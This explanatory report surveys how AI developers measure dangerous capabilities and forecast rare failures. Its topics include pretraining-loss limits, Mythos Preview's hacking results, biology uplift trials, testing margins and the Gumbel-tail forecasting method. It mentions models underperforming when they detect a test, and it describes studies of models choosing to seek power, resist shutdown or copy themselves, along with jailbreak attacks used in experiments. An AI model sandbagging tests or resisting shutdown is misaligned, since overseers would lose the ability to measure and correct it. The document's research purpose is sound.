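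In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that developers compare models by a different marker, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Developers would agree on a level of loss and not go below it until they could understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, partly because pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's own models illustrate the problem. The right-hand column is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

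| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the most capable of the four. Kaplan also warns that developers could make their loss look worse and lose almost nothing by it, because customers don't pay for low loss. He adds that a cap would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that companies could game the measure, but would still accept it as part of a wider set of limits.

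Loss may be more useful as a warning that something is coming than as a line between safe and dangerous. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss on OpenAI's test data falls to between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's best internal model reached 0.732 in November 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, about seven times faster than from 2022 to 2025. At that pace OpenAI would reach 0.70 less than three months after November, so the warning would be short. It also wouldn't identify the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

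### Are sudden abilities an artefact of scoring?

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities themselves appear suddenly. Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if small language models lack it and larger ones have it. On arithmetic, accuracy stayed near zero as models grew and then climbed steeply. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the steepness often came from the scoring. A sum counts as correct only if every digit is correct, so the score behaves like the success rate of a chain of steps that must all succeed. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly with size.

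This explains the shape of the curve but doesn't make the danger less real. Partial credit is a good way to follow a model's progress, but an attacker who completes nine steps out of ten may do no harm. For many catastrophes the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one, and it does rise steeply. The practical lesson from Schaeffer's work is that developers should also measure success on the separate steps, because it improves visibly while the chance of completing the whole task is still close to zero.

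Later work revived part of the original claim. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks models performed no better than chance until pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even when the scoring gave partial credit. But loss doesn't fully predict ability either. In the figures for GPT-4o and o3, ability rose a lot while loss hardly changed.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that test scores can rank models but can't show how far apart they are. A small increase in score might reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. If so, whether a plot of scores over time bends or jumps depends partly on which questions the test's designers chose. For questions about risk, it would be better to plot money stolen or systems breached, though those figures are usually available only after the harm has occurred.

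### Did Claude Mythos Preview break the trend?

The clearest recent candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic considered the model's hacking ability so dangerous that it gave access only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing, to let them secure their software first.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these tests measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. In one simulated attack by AISI, Mythos Preview completed the whole sequence in 3 of 10 attempts, and every other model failed all ten.

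A result like that can come from a modest improvement in the underlying skills. In the 32-step model, 85% reliability on each step gives a 5% chance of at least one complete run in ten attempts, and 95% reliability gives an 88% chance. Ten attempts are also very few, so a model that fails all of them could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%.

The evidence for a jump in finding new flaws is weaker. At 21 organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organizations may have found more flaws because they searched harder. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were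 already very good at finding flaws.

The size of the jump in general ability depends on where the analyst starts the new trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) reports that growth on Anthropic's index was 1.86 times as fast if the break comes at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28 times as fast if it comes at Opus 4.6, the last model before Mythos Preview. A slope based on so few models is weak evidence by itself. The next release, Opus 4.7, was back on the old trend line. *Claude Mythos #3* (2026), also by Mowshowitz, attributes the jump to a larger model and the time that had passed, and argues that the trend shows no break once both are accounted for.

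Later figures look more like a faster trend than a single jump. On Anthropic's index, its internal models rose 10.5 points, from 175.8 in August 2026 to 186.3 in November. At the pace before Mythos Preview, they would have gained about four. AISI has also struggled to keep its estimates current. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

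None of this settles whether danger jumped. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that early fears about the model looked overstated by May. Restricted access may be part of the reason, so a quiet month is weak evidence that wide release would have been safe. Epoch AI expects that wide availability would require much faster patching to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

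A real threshold might lie at the point where attackers become faster than defenders. If companies take 30 days to install a patch and attackers need 60 days to build an exploit from it, most systems are patched in time. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 20 days, the same systems are exposed for the last ten days before each patch is installed. A fixed capability level in an AI company's policy can't capture this threshold, because it also depends on the defenders' speed, and those who patch within ten days would still be ahead.

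### What happened when novices had AI's help

Hacking tests measure what a model can do alone, but the usual concern with biological weapons is uplift, which is how much an AI system's help increases a person's chance of causing harm. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested for uplift in a real laboratory, using harmless materials and a series of tasks that stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

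The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone and without instructions in 39 four-hour sessions. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading AI models with the safety classifiers switched off, while the other 76 had only the internet. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

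Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) managed this. With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The gap was widest in growing cells, where 69% of people with AI succeeded against 55% of those without it, but this could also be due to chance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

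Within the tasks, however, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The exception was the last step of assembling DNA, a task on which the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A chain with a hard step would produce this pattern, in which help with most of the steps makes no visible change in the final result. The pattern is also a reason for concern about later models, which have improved greatly since mid-2025 and might do better at that step.

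The simple chain model doesn't fully fit. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.7. Hong and colleagues' estimate for the whole sequence is only 1.3, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. One likely reason is that the tasks weren't independent, since a careful and persistent person tends to do well at all of them, with or without AI.

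The trial is close to Karnofsky's idea of a limit eval, and it shows how slow such tests are. It ended in August 2025, but the results didn't come out until February 2026. By then companies had released newer models, and the results might not apply to them.

### A score just below the threshold

Even a quick test gives an uncertain answer. Suppose a developer's policy requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve 60% of a certain class of hacking problems. The developer gives its new model 200 such problems. The model solves 114, or 57%, so it appears to be below the threshold.

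For a score of 57% on 200 problems, the standard error is √(0.57 × 0.43 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 50% to 64%, and if the developer had no prior view of the model's ability, there is about a 20% chance that the true rate is above 60%. If the score represents the reliability of each step in a ten-step attack, the chance of completing the attack is about 0.1% at the bottom of the interval and 1.2% at the top, a twelvefold difference.

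More test problems would narrow the interval, but they wouldn't remove errors that push every score the same way. The testers may have used poor prompts or given the model too little time or too few tools, and a determined attacker might do better. A model might also score below its ability because it detects that it is being tested. The developer will also keep improving the model, or the software around it, before the next test.

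A safety margin covers these gaps. Suppose the developer wants no more than a 5% chance of clearing a model whose true rate is 60%. To allow for chance error alone, it must require safeguards at a score of about 54%. If better prompting could add five points, that threshold drops to 49%. If ability also rises by two points a month and the next test is three months away, it drops to 43%. The model that scored 57% would then need safeguards, but so would many safe models. For example, a model with a true rate of 50% would trigger them about 97% of the time.

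That drawback explains why companies don't just choose an enormous margin. Karnofsky's easy tests used to provide a large margin with little effort, since a model that couldn't answer exam questions about pathogens was nowhere near being able to guide an amateur. Once models pass the easy tests, that margin is gone. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) warns that this is happening. Companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that its risk can't exceed some level, and fewer and fewer tests are hard enough to show this. In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model but thought the process behind it was "breaking down".

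Testing before release can also come too late, because a developer may first use its strongest models internally for months, including for AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access who could test such models before the public sees them. Kaplan also favours a pause of some days between finishing a new model and using it to speed up research, to give the evaluators time to finish testing.

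### Slow recovery as a warning sign

Ecologists instead watch how quickly a system recovers from small disturbances, because a lake or forest tends to recover more slowly as it nears a critical point. The marble on the tilting slope shows why. As the dip gets shallower, its sides get less steep, so the marble takes longer to roll back after a nudge.

In the model x³/3 + αx, with friction strong enough to stop the marble from overshooting, a small displacement shrinks at a rate of 2√(−α). The rate is 4 when α is −4, 2 when α is −1 and 0.2 when α is −0.01. Recovery near the critical point therefore takes twenty times as long as it did when α was −4, although the marble's resting place has moved only from 2 to 0.1. Random nudges also add up instead of dying out, so the marble's position varies more and each measurement resembles the previous one more closely. An observer can track these changes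 without knowing α or where the critical point lies.

The ecologist Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested the idea on a whole lake. They gradually added largemouth bass, a predator, until the food web reorganized around it, and compared the lake with an undisturbed one nearby. In 2011, they reported that warning signs had appeared more than a year before the change was complete. But the method can fail. A large enough shock can tip a system that showed no slowing, and recovery can slow for reasons unrelated to a critical point.

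There seems to be no tested equivalent of this warning signal for deployed AI systems, and we should not expect one for many of the dangers above. The ten-step attack becomes more likely as reliability rises, but it has no stable state to return to after a disturbance, so there is no recovery that could slow down. Pretraining loss and step-by-step scores measure a model's progress but don't show whether a system is losing stability.

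The method could suit settings where AI systems interact. In the invented electricity market, analysts could measure how long prices take to recover from a small shock as the copies' share of trades approaches 60%. Among agents that pass errors to one another, they could track how many further failures a typical error causes. Companies that run large groups of agents already have most of the necessary records. Nobody has shown that these measures give a usable warning before a real failure, or how often they would raise a false alarm.

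### Harm that accumulates

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether catastrophe must involve a single threshold crossing. The paper contrasts "decisive" risks, such as an abrupt takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" ones. Manipulation, insecure systems, surveillance, economic disruption and loss of trust could each do limited damage and reinforce one another. Over time they would weaken a society until it collapses after an event it could once have survived.

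Capability thresholds are badly suited to danger that comes from the combined effect of many models and incidents, for which no single developer is responsible. Every model involved might stay below its developer's limits, and every incident might stay below the severity threshold in SB 53.

Risk can also grow this way without a critical point. Suppose a society suffers ten shocks a year, with exponentially distributed sizes that average one unit, and collapses if a shock exceeds its capacity to cope. Collapse comes about once in 16,000 years if capacity is 12 units, about once in 40 years if it is 6, and about once in two years if it is 3, and there is no particular capacity at which the danger starts.

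The usual reply is that accumulation can itself reach a critical point, as a small change to the example shows. Capacity now has a ceiling of 12 units, small harms remove w units a year, and the society restores an amount equal to a quarter of its remaining capacity each year, up to the ceiling. At full capacity it can restore 3 units a year. While w is below 3, capacity stays at 12 and nothing seems wrong. Once w exceeds 3, repairs can't keep up, and each loss of capacity reduces the next year's repairs, so capacity falls faster each year.

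This reply fits Kasirzadeh's argument better than it first appears to, because the accumulative account also ends with a trigger setting off a collapse. But the control parameter in that account would be the yearly burden of small harms relative to society's ability to repair them, and no test of a single model measures that.

Slow recovery could be a warning sign here. If a shock knocks capacity down from 12 to 10, a society recovers fully in 1.2 years when w is 1, 2.8 years when w is 2, and 7.2 years when w is 2.4. When w is 2.5, it never recovers, even though w is still below 3. To use this sign, someone would have to record how long hospitals, courts, banks and news organizations take to recover from AI-related incidents, and whether that time is getting longer.

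## How can failures too rare to appear in testing be forecast?

A developer can forecast failures too rare to appear in testing by measuring how close each test input comes to causing one, then extrapolating from the inputs that come closest. Counting failures is less informative, because a count of zero gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, and for a widely used model that limit may still allow thousands of failures.

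### What a clean test shows

Suppose a model gets through 1,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^1000. At a rate of 0.3% the chance is 5%, and at higher rates it is smaller. So with 95% confidence, the true rate is no higher than about 0.3%. For n trials without a failure, the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming to have had no deaths or complications in their operations.

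The 0.3% rate is an upper limit, equivalent to about 3,000 failures in a million uses, and not a forecast. The real number could be 1,000, ten or none, and the test gives little evidence about which. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also cautions against treating zero observed failures as a failure rate.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how often a test would find no failures in a model that fails at a given rate. In the table, 520 prompts is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and 2,100 is the size of the largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed.

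| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

Testing that finds no failures is good evidence against common failures but almost no evidence against rare ones. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence takes about 300 trials without a failure, and ruling out a rate of 1 in a million takes about three million.

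Real tests are usually weaker than these figures suggest, because the trials aren't independent. Test prompts often come in families of paraphrases, and a model that refuses one prompt in a family tends to refuse the others. Suppose each family has 25 prompts and the correlation between responses is 0.1. Under the standard correction that Kaur uses, 520 prompts are then equivalent to about 150 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. The limit also applies only to inputs like those in the test. Kaur found that benchmark prompts resemble one another about three times as closely as they resemble ordinary users' requests.

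OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method in which a new model answers in past conversations in place of the old one. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations, and its estimates of how often undesired behaviours would occur after release had a median error of a factor of 1.5. But OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, a rate at which a failure would still happen 5,000 times in a billion messages.

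### From pass or fail to a probability

A pass-or-fail result does not show how likely an input is to cause a failure. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same input can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. The elicitation probability of an input, p, is the chance that it makes the model produce a specified unwanted behaviour. Two inputs may both get refusals in a test even if p is 1 in 50 for one and 1 in a billion for the other.

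Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models without using jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it answered each one once, but 74% produced at least one harmful answer when it answered each one 10,000 times. Most of the requests that had looked safe after one answer therefore had a small chance of producing a harmful one.

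Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, used these small probabilities to build a forecasting method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They observed that much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few inputs with the highest p, and that the highest p grows in a regular way as the number of inputs increases. Anthropic's summary of the same title for general readers compares the method to taking a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down.

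### Extending the line

The method starts with a test set of m inputs, drawn from the same distribution as the inputs the model will meet in deployment. The developer measures p for each input and converts it to an elicitation score

ψ = −log(−log p)

using natural logarithms. A higher p gives a higher score. The score is −2.63 when p is one in a million, −2.22 when p is one in 10,000 and 0.37 when p is 50%.

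Next the developer ranks the scores and estimates how rare each one is. The i-th highest of m scores is treated as one that a fraction i/(m + 1) of all inputs would reach. In a test of 1,000 inputs, the highest score stands for roughly the one-in-1,000 input and the tenth highest for the one-in-100 input. The developer then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores by least squares:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

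Here S(ψ) is the fraction of inputs that score above ψ, so this is an exceedance curve for scores. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. To forecast the score that one input in n exceeds, the developer solves the line for ψ:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

and converts the answer back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)). This is the form that Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give. The formula printed by Jones and colleagues has the wrong sign in front of b.

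Suppose that in a test of 1,000 inputs, p is one in a million for the one-in-100 input and one in 10,000 for the one-in-1,000 input. For simplicity, this example uses the line through these two points instead of fitting all ten. Then a is about −5.68 and b is about −19.5, and the line gives the following forecasts.

| Input | −log₁₀ p | p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
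| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

The middle column shows the pattern without the double logarithm. Each time inputs become ten times rarer, −log₁₀ p shrinks to two-thirds of its previous value. This is a power law, but it relates p to the number of inputs and is not a distribution of losses. (With the misprinted sign, the forecast for the one-in-100,000 input would be above 99%.)

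The double logarithm also keeps forecast probabilities below 100%, because p stays under that limit even if the line on the ψ scale rises indefinitely. In the example, p rises a hundredfold between the one-in-100 input and the one-in-1,000 input. If it kept rising at that pace, it would reach 100% at the one-in-100,000 input and an impossible 10,000% at the one-in-a-million input.

Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line. The highest of many scores can follow only the three families of distributions that Fisher and Tippett identified, and a straight line corresponds to the Gumbel family, for which ξ is zero. Jones and colleagues therefore call this the Gumbel-tail method. This ξ describes the scores, not the sizes of losses, so the forecast does not estimate how much harm a failure would do.

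Jones and colleagues offer an intuition, rather than a proof, for why the scores should belong to the Gumbel family. They draw an analogy with the scaling laws of deep learning, in which the logarithm of pretraining loss falls linearly with the logarithm of computation. Like training, trying more inputs and keeping the most dangerous one is a search, though a crude one, so it might follow a similar law.

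According to Schwarzer and Niekum, the forecast assumes that the line stays nearly straight up to deployment scale and that the test contains the kinds of input that will score highest in deployment. Either assumption can fail, sometimes badly.

### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities, each suited to a different concern.

**Worst-query risk** is the highest p among n inputs, where p is the probability that an input produces the unwanted behaviour. In the example, the forecast for 100,000 inputs is 1.7%, or about once in every 60 tries of the worst input. This risk matters if an attacker can find that input and reuse it.

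**Behaviour frequency** is the fraction of inputs whose p exceeds a chosen level. It counts only inputs that cause the behaviour regularly, rather than by a rare accident. A developer finds it by starting from the chosen level of p and reading the matching fraction off the line. In the example, about one input in 2.6 million has a p above 10%, and one in 2.4 billion has a p above 50%.

**Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n inputs once:

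1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Jones and colleagues forecast these rare failures by simulating a deployment, drawing a value of p for each input. They use the measured values for ordinary inputs and the fitted line for inputs too rare to be in the test.

If the line in the example held for all inputs, the average p would be about one in 750,000. The chance of at least one failure would be 0.1% in 1,000 uses, 12% in 100,000 and 74% in a million. More than 90% of the expected failures would come from inputs rarer than one in 1,000. A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test inputs once would almost certainly see no failures, even though a million uses would probably produce at least one. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that aggregate risk could be high even when no single input had a high p.

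### How accurate were the forecasts?

To check the method, Jones and colleagues needed simulated deployments large enough to contain rare inputs but small enough to measure in full. For the misuse tests, they chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and had a model write 100,000 queries on each, meant to elicit harmful information. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024, and their base versions. In most of these tests, p was the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model's word probabilities without generating answers.

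The forecasts of worst-query risk used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, and each was compared with the actual highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The log-normal baseline, a simpler method included for comparison, fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the test set instead of fitting a line to the top ten.

The table gives average errors on a logarithmic scale, where an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of 10 and an error of 2 means it was wrong by a factor of 100. The last two rows come from a separate experiment on misaligned choices.

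| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices, behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The Gumbel-tail method was better in every row, but its average error of 1.7 is still large, equivalent to a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The absolute errors were small, below two percentage points, because the probability of any one exact sentence is usually tiny.

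Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the average error of the Gumbel-tail forecasts by 0.68, but cut the baseline's by only 0.08. Anthropic's summary gives a more favourable figure for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of which were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

A forecast that is too low may lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The Gumbel-tail method usually erred towards caution, underestimating worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

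The gap between the methods was widest for behaviour frequency, which Jones and colleagues forecast only for levels of p so high that the test set wasn't expected to contain an input above them. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were wrong by a factor of about six, and the baseline by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. A small error in predicting the level of p in the tail can become a huge error in predicting how rare a given level is. The baseline also got worse as the test set grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, so more data on ordinary inputs didn't compensate for a wrong assumption about the tail.

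The forecasts used 1,000 queries to predict aggregate risk in simulated deployments of 10,000 to 500,000 queries. Their average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of 20, which was about half the baseline's error on the logarithmic scale.

A single exact sentence is a poor measure of misuse, because a model could give the same information in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. With test sets of up to 1,000 queries and deployments of up to 10,000, the average error for worst-query risk was 0.17, a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the highest p in the test set would also be the highest in deployment gave an error of 0.47, a factor of three. When p stayed below 50% in the test set but exceeded it in deployment, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time. This test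 is closer to what a developer wants to know, but p was much higher than for exact sentences, which leaves less room for large logarithmic errors.

### Misaligned choices

Failures can also occur when nobody is attacking the model. Developers who build products on a language model usually give it a system prompt, which is a standing instruction, for example to act as a sales or medical assistant. An unlucky choice of system prompt could make the model more likely to misbehave.

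Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts and combined them with multiple-choice questions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions tested whether the model would seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. One, for example, asked whether it would resist or accept a temporary shutdown for necessary updates. Here p is the probability that the model picks the misaligned answer under a given system prompt.

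The forecasts of the highest p were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. But the advantage was smaller where forecasts matter most, on questions for which no system prompt in the test set had raised p above 50%, with average errors of 14 points for the forecasts and 18 for the baseline. When Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well. A model's choice between two written options also may not predict well what it would do in a real task.

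### What the tests leave open

The largest deployments in the worst-query tests were 900 times the size of the smallest test sets. A service that handles a billion queries a day is a million times the size of a test with 1,000 inputs. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, but checking it directly would require measuring p for a billion queries. The models tested are also several generations old, and they answered single queries without extended reasoning. Many current systems work through long tasks and use tools, so the same pattern may not hold for them.

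Measuring p can itself take a lot of computation, because an input with a p of one in 10,000 produces only about one failure in 10,000 answers, and the forecast needs p for many inputs. Angell and colleagues reduce the computation with importance sampling. They sample answers from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then give each failure less weight to correct for the alteration. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of one in 10,000 in the original model and one in ten in the copy. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 50 would be harmful, and each would count as one-thousandth of a failure. The estimate is then 0.05 failures in 500 answers, or one in 10,000, which matches the probability in the original model.

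In their experiments, this method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester couldn't use it on most commercial models without the developer's help. They also found that an innocent-looking rewording of a request could change its p by several orders of magnitude. Knowing p precisely for one wording therefore helps little with another, so the test set needs many wordings of each request.

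Jones and colleagues suggest that developers keep using the method after release, tracking the highest p among real queries as they arrive and updating the forecast with each batch. A developer who has already measured p for ten million real queries has to extrapolate only tenfold to forecast the next hundred million.

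## When do forecasts of rare failures go wrong?

A forecast that extends a line from test scores goes wrong when the true curve bends beyond the tested range, or when real use includes a rare kind of input that the tests lack. Any statistical forecast can also go wrong if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, or if copies of one model all fail on the same day. Failing together leaves the average number of failures unchanged but makes the worst days far worse.

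### Why the line misses

Each test score reflects p, the chance that an input makes a model produce an unwanted behaviour. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the error in forecasting the highest score in deployment has three main parts:

forecast − actual = T + C − G

T is noise, C comes from the curvature of the tail, and G comes from rare kinds of input that only deployment contains.

The forecast would be noisy even if the tail were perfectly straight. The method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as belonging to the one-in-1,001 input, but the test inputs are drawn at random, so the top input's true rarity varies. In 18% of tests it is rarer than one in 5,000, and in 14% it is more common than one in 500. On a logarithmic scale, the top inputs are on average a little rarer than the method assumes, which makes the line too steep and the forecast too high. In the previous section's example,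 with a deployment ten times the size of the test, this would roughly double the forecast p. T has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale. A different rule for assigning rarities can remove the average error but not the scatter.

C depends on the model. The forecast is too low when the scores have a tail heavier than exponential, and too high when the tail is lighter. In the same example, the line predicts a p of 0.22% for the one-in-10,000 input, which is almost five times too low if the true p is 1% and almost five times too high if it is 0.047%.

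G can be much larger. Suppose one input in 100,000 uses a new style of jailbreak that works half the time. A test of 1,000 inputs has a 99% chance of containing none of these, while a million uses contain about ten. The line still gives 6.5% as the highest p in a million uses, though the true figure is 50%. The expected number of failures rises from 1.3 to 6.3, but the test scores don't reflect this increase. A better forecasting method can't help if the model's behaviour on common inputs carries no information about its behaviour on the rare kind.

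Some checks of forecasting methods can't detect this problem. Angell and colleagues predicted the worst-case risk on unseen requests quite accurately, but they had randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests. Almost every "unseen" request was therefore a new wording of one already used to make the forecast.

### Forecasts on real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations. The unwanted behaviour was a reply that begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and made each forecast from 44 prompts.

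For all eleven models, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was worst, the true highest p was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Both extremes came from models in the Gemma 3 family, and larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

In the tests by Jones and colleagues, the method underestimated the worst query only 34% of the time. Their test sets were larger and their misuse queries covered only 19 topics, so a test probably contained most of the kinds of query in the simulated deployment, but real users are more varied. On the other hand, the factors of 5 to 246 come from each model's worst deployment size, and an offensive first word is a crude measure of harm.

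Forecasts on real prompts can also be too high. With 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 in deployment, the forecast was too high on average for four of five other measurements on WildChat, including the length and toxicity of replies. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that some of these scores have a ceiling, so the true curve flattens near it while the forecast line keeps rising.

### Training a model to fail predictably

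The shape of the tail depends on the model, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They randomly split a large set of inputs into a small mock test and a large mock deployment, and use the test to forecast the highest scores in the deployment. They then adjust the model's weights to reduce the forecast's squared error, and repeat with new splits.

A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one trial without a safeguard, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of an unwanted answer rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks any adjustment that would directly raise an input's risk score.

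Researchers tested whether training a model can make its rare failures easier to forecast, using two artificial settings. In the first, a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, was given a secret password and told never to reveal it. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised against that model, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. This training cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold, and a typical forecast went from being wrong by a factor of about 57 to a factor of about 1.8. Training the model only to leak less, or correcting the forecast afterwards, cut the squared error less than 6-fold.

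The second setting was a simulated grid in which an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding traps. Only about 0.15% of layouts had traps. The method cut the squared error 14-fold, but ordinary training for better performance did just as well, cutting it 15-fold. The method did better only after a further correction to the forecasts, with a 52-fold reduction compared with 26-fold for ordinary training.

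Schwarzer and Niekum built both settings so that the original forecast would fail, which left a lot of room for improvement. In their first attempt on real toxic prompts, the trained models' replies collapsed, mostly into strings of asterisks. A version that keeps the model close to its original behaviour cut the squared error on such prompts 3.2-fold, and the model could still answer normally. They have tried the method only on language models of up to 8 billion parameters.

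Training against a risk score can also make the score a worse measure of risk. The password score covered only the first token of a reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later. To check, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model before and after training. The model leaked the password in 388 replies before training and in none after. That is reassuring for the attacks in the sample, but a developer can train only on the kinds of input it has thought to collect, and a new jailbreak could still produce a large G.

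### Estimating tiny probabilities directly

Another option is to estimate the probability of failure from the model's internal workings. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes doing this without finding an input that causes a failure. Suppose a model acts catastrophically only when 20 internal features are all active, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. An analyst could calculate this from ordinary inputs, even though no test would produce the event.

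The estimate assumes that the features are independent, and it can be far too low if they aren't. If one input in a million is an unusual request that activates all 20 features together, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁶, which is 10³⁴ times the estimate. The center's more general method models how the distribution of activity changes from layer to layer in the network, but it still relies on approximations that may miss this kind of dependence.

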